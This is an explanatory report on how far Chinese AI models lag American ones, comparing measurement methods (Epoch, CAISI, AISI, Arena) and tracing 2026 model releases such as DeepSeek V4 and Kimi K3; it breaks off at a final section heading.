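# Forecasting the US–China AI race over six to twelve months

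## What would it mean to lead the AI race, and why ask about the next six to twelve months?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, and politicians in Washington commonly call the competition between the two countries a race. Donald Trump said in a July 2025 speech that "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised to win it, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reported.

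Officials who think the American lead is about to vanish will want different rules from officials who think it is safe. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argued in its May 2026 policy paper *2028* that prompt action by Washington might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Two months later, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released a model nearly as good as the best American ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not expected such a model for at least another six months, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*.

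### Terms and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model loses that status as better ones appear. The lag between the countries is the age, in months, of the American frontier model that the best Chinese model now matches.

Developers train a model by running a very large calculation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are useful. Compute is the computing power used to train a model, test it and run it for customers. It comes from specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. Export controls are the US rules on which chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to China and which ones Chinese firms may use. The first broad rules on AI chips date from October 2022.

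Customers can use a closed model only through its developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared using a closed model to eating at a restaurant and using an open one to getting the recipe. He acknowledged that the comparison is a little generous, since many developers who publish weights keep their training data private. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers everywhere do it to some extent, and American companies accuse Chinese rivals of doing it to their models on a very large scale.

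Five American developers matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models and sold shares to the public in November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called it the biggest such offering ever. Google makes the Gemini models and designs many of its own chips. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models, once the usual choice among open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI makes the Grok models. It merged with the rocket company SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI five months later, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

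WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traces the ownership of China's leading AI start-ups. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023, out of a hedge fund that Liang already ran. Its R1 model startled American investors in early 2025. Yang Zhilin's Moonshot, a Beijing company founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, makes the GLM models and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance are much larger and older. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs Doubao, the AI app with the most monthly users in China, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). A ranking of the Chinese companies makes them look more separate than they are, because Alibaba holds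 stakes in three of the five start-ups that WireScreen examined, including Moonshot, while selling models that compete with theirs.

### What there is to lead in

The simplest meaning of "leading" is having the best model, judged by benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Western experts generally put American developers around six months ahead, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). Another measure is the number of top models. The United States had 50 in 2025 and China had 30, according to Stanford figures summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

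A country can also lead by having the most compute, and here the American advantage is far larger. American firms controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026 and Chinese firms about 10 percent, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). American firms also planned to spend more. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

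A country can lead on some measures of use while trailing in compute. Chinese developers have perhaps a seventh of the American compute, but they have overtaken American developers in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. By early 2026 outside developers were also uploading more new models built on Chinese models than on American ones, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The compute shortage and the wide use may well be connected, because whoever downloads a model supplies the chips to run it, so a developer short of compute can still reach users around the world by giving its weights away.

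Downloads bring in little money, though, and American companies earn far more from the use of their models. Other measures of use are also incomplete. Gordon reports that in one week of July 2026 Chinese models handled 57 percent of the text that US firms processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. That figure excludes firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In China, government programmes push AI into factories, hospitals and schools, and the country also installs more robots, so a Chinese lead in domestic use could grow without any foreign customers.

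Military use is harder to judge because outsiders have no good way to compare how the two countries' systems would perform in a war. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, treat military use as a separate contest and think China has a structural advantage, since the state can steer commercial technology to the armed forces while the Pentagon buys slowly. Anthropic points to Chinese military purchases of commercial systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, but that evidence covers only purchasing.

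The remaining definition of leading is being the first to build self-improving AI, meaning systems that do the research needed to build their own successors. If each generation speeds up the next, a small lead could quickly become a large one, so many people in the American laboratories expect this contest to decide the others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set 2028 as the target for fully automating this research, according to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*.

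Which of these counts as leading is partly a question of values. Anthropic ranks having the best model first because it thinks capability drives most of the rest, but it concedes that China could make up for a weaker model by putting it to use faster. Edelman cares more about how widely an economy uses AI than about "who's going to get the blue ribbon first". Forecasters have a practical reason to focus on the best model, since public test scores arrive within days or weeks of a release, whereas an advantage in factories or armies may take years to show.

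### Is it a race?

People often conflate two objections to the word "race". One is that there is no finish line, and the other is that China is not pursuing the goal Americans have in mind.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes the first objection, which is that AI has no equivalent of the space race's Moon landing. Knowledge also spreads to competitors. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that letting a model reason at length before answering works, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. On this view, a leader who speeds up speeds up the followers too. Anthropic, which strongly wants the United States to stay ahead, likewise says that "race" wrongly implies a point at which one side secures victory.

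The finish line could be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any mental task a person can, or the superintelligence that might follow. Believers argue that the first country to get there would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to dominate the world. The writer Dan Wang doubts it, in a passage that the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length. Wang argues that Chinese laboratories are so close behind that the advantage would have to be decisive at once, and that America could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, adds that being first to the bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War, but coming second, third or fourth mattered much less in the Cold War. So the importance of reaching AGI first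 depends on how powerful the technology proves to be and how hostile the two countries are when it arrives.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sums up the second objection, which concerns China's aims, by calling the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". In his view, they take AI very seriously and want it used throughout the economy, but reaching AGI first is not their overriding goal. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) made the same argument. Qian thinks this reading has become harder to defend. China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions exploring paths to AGI and treats it as separate from ordinary general-purpose models. Many Chinese scientists expect to reach AGI through robots that learn from the physical world, a slower route than the American one. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026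 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. American laboratories describe similar developments as a step towards self-improvement.

Both accounts can be right, because Chan is mostly describing what the government wants and Qian what laboratories do. For a forecast of the next year, the laboratories are the better guide. Someone who inferred in early 2026 from Beijing's interest in deployment that Chinese models would stay well behind would have been surprised in July. Moonshot's pricing also seems to reflect a change of aim. It charged $15 for a million tokens of output (roughly 750,000 words) from its new Kimi K3, against about $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $50 for Anthropic's Fable, so it seems to be competing on quality as well as price. Some of the measured lag may therefore have reflected what Chinese companies chose to build, which they can change faster than they can overcome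 a shortage of chips.

Some of those who talk about an AI race have a stake in it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how American technology companies were invoking Chinese competition to fend off regulation as early as 2018. Anthropic competes with the companies whose chip supply it wants Washington to restrict, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused it of treating its beliefs about China as articles of faith. Their claims may still be true, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain.

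Even if the AI race never ends, forecasters can ask questions about it that have answers, such as who will have the best model on 1 June.

### An awkward length of time

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and when it can be checked. Today's ranking is usually a decent guess for the next few weeks, while five or ten years is long enough for things that change slowly, such as chip factories and power stations, to affect the ranking. Six to twelve months falls between the two.

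Six to twelve months is also about as long as the lag itself. Write A(t) for the ability of the best American model at date t, and L for the lag. The best Chinese model then has ability A(t − L). If L is six months and stays there, the best Chinese model six months from now will have ability A(t), the same as the best American model today. So a forecaster in December already has a fair idea of what Chinese models will be able to do in June, but doesn't know how good the best American model will be by then or whether L will hold.

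L is very uncertain. In June 2026, Edelman said that how far ahead the Americans were depended on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months." Counting from December 2026, Chinese developers would match today's best American models in March 2027 if L is three months and in June 2028 if it is 18.

A developer may release one or two major new models in six to twelve months, with smaller updates in between. Those updates now come quickly. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026, about a month after Grok 4.5. A forecast over this period has to allow for several releases that could change the ranking, on dates that companies rarely announce far ahead.

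Governments can act just as fast. In mid-2026, US officials briefly cut off some foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models, and chip rules can change by announcement. Building data centres takes longer. New power supplies in the United States wait a long time for a grid connection, and developers have announced far more data centres than are on track to be completed, Edelman said in the Brookings discussion. Most of the compute that will matter within a year is therefore already built or under construction. Who will use it is less certain, because one company can rent another's data centre, as Anthropic did in a deal with SpaceX.

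### Three different forecasts

"Who will be ahead?" can be a question about countries or about companies, and the first is usually easier to answer. Suppose, for illustration, that four American developers each have a 22 percent chance of holding the best model next June, and all the Chinese developers together have 12 percent. A forecaster who says "an American company" has an 88 percent chance of being right, compared with at most 22 percent for one who names a single company. The leading country can stay the same for years while the leading company changes every few months, and Arbel and Tokson describe the laboratories as trading places monthly. The lead also shifts among Chinese companies. Z.ai was the favourite in June 2026, until Kimi K3 appeared in July and Z.ai's shares fell 40 percent in two days.

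Each side's strategy is a separate thing to forecast. One question is whether Chinese developers will keep releasing their models' weights. In May 2026 Anthropic saw them starting to keep their best models closed, but in July Moonshot promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, its strongest model. Another is whether Washington will block Chinese models from the American market. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that Trump was threatening to do so in July. A handful of people make these decisions, sometimes in response to the latest release, and trends in test scores don't account for them. Questions about strategy also need tighter wording than questions about rankings. An answer to "Will the United States get tougher on Chinese AI?" can never be marked right or wrong, so a forecaster could instead ask, "Will a federal rule in force on 1 June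 2027 bar American companies from using Kimi models?"

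## How far apart are American and Chinese models, and why do the measurements disagree?

In April 2026 Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the field, reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". About two weeks later the US government's testing body estimated that DeepSeek's new flagship model was roughly eight months behind. Both assessments covered models available that spring.

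For the first half of 2026, most estimates given in months put the gap between American and Chinese models at four to eight. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks the testers chose, and a surprising amount comes from how the gap is calculated.

### Counting the lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has the longest record. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about a year older, scores 130. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It then gives each model the score that best fits all of that model's results, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

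Epoch measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model available and finding the last day on which the leading American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. Across all days from 2023 to December 2025, when the record stops, the lag averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

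Epoch AI has a newer estimate of a slightly different gap, how far the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one. That lag averaged four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Comparing open with closed models is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

Epoch's previous figure for how far open models trail closed ones, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on the closest like-for-like comparison the lag grew slightly, to four. Comparing the four months with the older seven-month figure would wrongly suggest that China nearly halved the gap. The earlier open-weight figure was lower than seven months partly because American companies such as Meta made some of the best open models in those years.

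The estimated gap also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. In the newer estimate, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Requiring the open model to have a higher score increases the gap from four months to six. A third method converts the average difference in scores, eight ECI points, into time. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points equal about seven months of progress.

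Kimi K2.6 shows how this happens. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The American frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By the strict rule, K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. But each score could easily be wrong by several points, so Gemini 3 Pro may not really have been better. If the two were level, the count would start later and the lag would be shorter.

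Lags also differ by skill. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, looked only at hacking. It put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

Both ends of the four-to-seven-month range come from one Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tests models on simulated computer networks, where they have to carry out a whole attack by themselves. On one network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the networks as weaker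 evidence because it has few of them, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI has seen, and it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4

The eight-month figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4's overall ability came out close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

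CAISI borrowed its method from exam scoring, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together.

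The formula is easier to use as odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), because the difficulty δ cancels out. A single number therefore describes the gap between two models on every task.

CAISI reports models' abilities as Elo scores, which are best known from chess and are meaningful only relative to each other. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4's odds (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). CAISI's rule of thumb, which triples the odds for every 200 points, gives about 12.5 times.

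How large this gap looks depends on how hard the task is. If V4 solves a task 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If V4 solves it 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99 percent, and if V4 solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 61 percent. Two models that are far apart in ability will therefore look nearly equal on a test full of easy questions.

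CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of 28 points either way, which puts the ratio of odds between about 11 and 18. That margin covers chance variation on these tests but not the effect of choosing different tests, which the results on the nine benchmarks suggest is the larger uncertainty.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
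| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
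| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

On the last six rows, V4 is never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5, and on four of them it beats Opus 4.6, which was less than three months older. On the first three rows, it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. So most of the argument about how far V4 lagged is over how much those three benchmarks should count.

### Why V4 did better on DeepSeek's tests

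DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. The benchmark results in its technical report suggested a smaller gap. CAISI interpreted them as showing that V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

The measurements disagree partly because developers can decide which results to publish after seeing them, whereas CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand. Developers also train their models with the well-known public benchmarks in mind. Epoch reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers push harder for gains on the public ones. Distillation might have a similar effect, if a model picks up its teacher's most familiar skills more easily than the rest. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it less likely that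 a badly configured copy of V4 explains the disagreement.

V4's low scores could come from training aimed at public tests, from a real weakness at long and unfamiliar work, or from both. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are private, but they also involve long jobs or unfamiliar puzzles, so low scores on them fit either explanation. V4 also did badly on the hacking benchmark, even though that benchmark draws on challenges from an existing university platform. The cause may not matter to someone who wants to use the model for long or unfamiliar work.

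CAISI's choice of tests is also open to objection. It built PortBench itself and had not released a full description when it published the evaluation, so outsiders could not check whether the benchmark was fair. V4's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. The weighting is debatable too, because CAISI gives each subject equal weight, however many benchmarks it contains. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each in this comparison, so each of these benchmarks makes up 20 percent of the total, while the three mathematics benchmarks share 20 percent. With PortBench's 10 percent, the three tests on which V4 did worst make up half the total. A user who cares mainly about mathematics and science could reasonably choose other weights and get a much shorter lag.

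The formula also treats a model's ability as a single number, which describes V4 poorly because it was near the frontier in mathematics but far from it in hacking.

Still, other evidence supports CAISI's main finding. AISI tested V4 on its simulated networks, and the model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. Eight months looks like a fair estimate of the gap on long tasks that a model must complete on its own, but too high for exam-style questions.

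The measurements also disagreed about Kimi K3 in July. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that the model was about 1.5 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems then made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 considers that index a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty.

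### What 2.7 percent means

The AI Index based its judgment that the gap had "effectively closed" on a 2.7 percent lead for Anthropic's top model in March 2026 (Business Today, 2026). The scores come from Arena (Rogelberg, 2026), a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo-type ratings. The American model had a rating of 1503 and the best Chinese model had 1464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

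That division is meaningless because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. If Arena added 1,000 to every score, the predicted results would stay the same, but the "gap" would shrink to 39 out of 2464, or 1.6 percent.

The 39-point lead means that the chance of a voter preferring the American model is 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent. That is a small lead, so the AI Index was right that the two models were close on Arena. But people often ask chatbots questions that both models can answer well, and voters may have no way of checking difficult answers, so a near-tie on Arena is compatible with a large gap on hard tasks. The same caution applies to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which relied on Arena rankings for web-page coding and text.

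Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

The Bloomberg figure seems to be based on LiveBench, a benchmark whose scores are the average share of correct answers. Percentage gaps make more sense there, because a score of zero means the model got nothing right, but they still depend on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's results, V4 scores 3 percent below GPT-5.5 on the SMT mathematics test and 44 percent below it on PortBench. The percentage gap can shrink because Chinese models are catching up or because both countries' models are nearing the maximum score.

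The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened when the questions changed. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, says the best American model led by only four points in January 2026. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index. It raised the weight of tests with non-public questions or answers from 45 to 60 percent, and four complex agent tasks now made up 55 percent of the total. On one new test, which asks models to do research by themselves, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. Overall, the best American model scored 58 on the new version and the best Chinese model scored 12 points, or 21 percent, lower. Less than three weeks earlier, China Daily gave the gap as 3 percent.

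By 8 December the gap had grown from 12 points to 18, because the best American score had risen from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score only from 46 to 47. The test stayed the same over that period, so the six-point increase reflects a real change in the models. The earlier increase from four points to 12 reflects changes in both the models and the test, and separating the two would require running January's models on October's questions.

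### How release dates move the lag

Even a perfect test would show a lag that rises and falls. Suppose American models improve steadily, and every six months a Chinese developer releases a model equal to the American frontier of four months earlier. On release day the lag is four months. Because the Chinese model then stays the same while American models improve, the lag grows by a month each month, reaching ten months just before the next Chinese release brings it back to four.

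In general, the lag s months after a release is 4 + s months, so it averages 4 + 6/2 = 7 months over the six-month cycle. Even with no change in the trend, someone who measured the lag just before a release and again just after it would report that China had closed most of the gap, while someone who measured it one month and then five months after the same release would report that America was pulling away.

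Epoch's measure behaves the same way. It counts the lag from the last day on which the best American model was no better than China's current best, so the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. The example also reproduces Epoch's average of seven months and minimum of four, though not the 14 months Chinese models took to pass GPT-4. At 14 ECI points a year, the gap in points would swing between about five and 12 and average eight, which is what Epoch found for open against closed models in early 2026. The example shows that ordinary release timing can produce swings of several months, though its agreement with Epoch's figures doesn't prove that real releases follow such a neat cycle.

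A snapshot taken just after a Chinese release should therefore show a shorter lag than the long-run trend, and for Kimi K3 it did. By scaling01's estimates, the model was about 5.3 months behind on the ECI, while the two countries' trend lines were 6.1 months apart. On the Artificial Analysis index, the model was 1.5 months behind and the trend lines were 2.9 months apart. Despite headlines about an erased lead, Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*. However, trend lines are slow to show a real break.

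Testers also measure the lag at different points in the release cycle. AISI compares the release dates of matching models, so its estimate of four to seven months is the lag on the day a Chinese model comes out. If a new Chinese model came out every six months, the average lag would be seven to ten months, because the lag grows between releases. If Chinese models came out every two months instead, each matching the American frontier of four months earlier, the average lag would fall from seven months to five, without any Chinese developer getting better at catching up.

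If the Americans are already ahead, a new American model immediately widens the gap in points but not the lag in months, which depends on when they passed the Chinese model's level. The two measures can therefore seem to conflict when both are right. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model had reached the level of a closed American one within 93 days, yet trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

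### Models that outsiders cannot test

These figures all compare models that outsiders can use. Epoch says its estimate may be too low because the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

Mythos Preview shows roughly how large this problem is. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 as part of a restricted programme, but its staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. On that date, the best public model in Epoch's table was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6. Mythos Preview would have scored about 161 by scaling01's estimate, which puts it nearly four months of progress ahead. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, so four months is more of an upper limit than a measurement. The public did not get a model of similar strength until Fable 5 in June.

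Unreleased models can also distort the lag in months. For example, a Chinese model might come out five months after the American model it matches. If the American developer had finished its model three months before release and the Chinese developer had finished its own one month before, the real lag would be 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 months. These numbers are invented, because developers rarely say when they finished a model. Chinese developers may also have better models than they have released, and if they held them back longer than the Americans did, the real lag would be shorter than the public one. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing delays American releases by perhaps a month more than Chinese ones, so the public lag probably understates the American lead, but by an unknown amount.

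Looking back and looking forward can also give different answers, as with the restricted model Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 matched American models that were about five months old. But if Chinese models stay on their trend line, they won't reach Mythos Preview's estimated level until around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Uncertainty in the trend alone makes the range about nine to 14 months. Policymakers who want to know how soon a particular ability will be available in China need the forward-looking number, though it is harder to estimate.

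Projections of this kind also assume that both countries carry on as they are. Some of what Chinese models can do derives from American technology, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), so a lag measured while American developers are working at full speed doesn't show what the lag would be if they slowed down.

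## How did the ranking of countries and companies change during 2026?

American models ranked first throughout 2026 on the two main indexes that combine many tests, the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index. Estimates of their lead over Chinese models ranged from a few weeks to nine months, and first place passed from one company to another several times.

### February to June

Nearly all the leading Chinese developers released new flagship models in the weeks before the Chinese New Year on 17 February, partly because they expected DeepSeek's V4 imminently and feared it would overshadow their own releases. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* estimated that the Chinese developers were within three months of the best American models. Z.ai intended GLM-5 to compete with Claude Opus 4.5, and Alibaba intended Qwen 3.5 to compete with Google's Gemini 3.

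DeepSeek didn't release V4 until April, and CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. V4 didn't give DeepSeek a clear lead in China either. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 the same month, and both models scored 44 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use in July.

Z.ai took the Chinese lead on 16 June with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on that index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2 in overall ability and the four-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. Z.ai had made a bolder claim, placing the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. On PortBench, the private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

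CAISI's two assessments are weak evidence that China gained two months on the United States between April and June. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent on the older hacking benchmark against V4's estimated 32 percent, but on the seven other benchmarks that both models took, they were within about two points of each other, and V4 was slightly ahead on PortBench. Some of the apparent gain probably came from a change in the mix of tests. The GLM-5.2 assessment left out abstract puzzles, which were among V4's weakest subjects, and added a second hacking benchmark.

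### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), nearly three times as many as K2.6 and almost four times as many as GLM-5.2.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the next day that K3 scored 57 on its index, third behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That was 13 points above K2.6, which was three months older. K3 also came first in a test of automating routine office software and second to Fable 5 in a private test of long office projects. It was no longer cheap to run, at an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When it lacked the right answer, it gave a wrong one 51 percent of the time, up from 39 percent for K2.6.

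Much of the excitement came from votes on Arena, where developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios cautioned that the model had been available for only hours, but two days later it declared in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead.

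Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 pointed out that the choice of tests favoured K3. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, none tested hacking or work with very long documents, and few tested serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

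Investors reacted immediately, and Z.ai's shares fell 40 percent. The company had listed in January at a value of $7 billion, and CAISI put it at about $65 billion on 17 July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. A valuation that high depends heavily on the company's prospects, so the shares fell sharply when it lost first place among Chinese developers.

K3 also attracted more customers than Moonshot could serve. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, the company had to pause new subscriptions, although developers could still pay to use the model through its programming interface. Interconnects suggested that Chinese laboratories could use a larger share of their few chips for training because they had fewer customers. K3's popularity weakened that advantage, since chips used to serve customers are unavailable for training the next model.

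### Had China caught up?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report on 18 July called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the usual view that China lagged by six to eight months, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

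Fedasiuk's figure is easy to reproduce from the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was about level there with Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released 49 days earlier, and behind Fable 5, which was 37 days old, so the lag was five to seven weeks. But scaling01 estimated K3's ECI score at about 155.5, which American models had passed roughly five months before. That estimate was preliminary, with a 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2, which covers nearly four months of progress at the recent American rate of 14 points a year. Even the top of the range was below Fable 5's score of about 160. "Caught up" was a fair description of K3's web design, and close to fair for everyday office work, but the evidence for general ability pointed to a lag of months.

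The gap was larger in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested K3 together and published their results on 23 July. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 41 percent on the same test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 earlier in July. The two sets of results may not be exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2's score differs by about three points between them, but they suggest that K3 was at least roughly three months behind in this skill.

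The testers also had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on the simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack means that a model can break into small, poorly protected systems. The UK–US test was narrow, and the testers called it preliminary. Still, K3 improved on GLM-5.2 by a lot in one month but remained far from the frontier. These results fit a lag of several months better than one of several weeks.

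### From "weeks" to "nine months"

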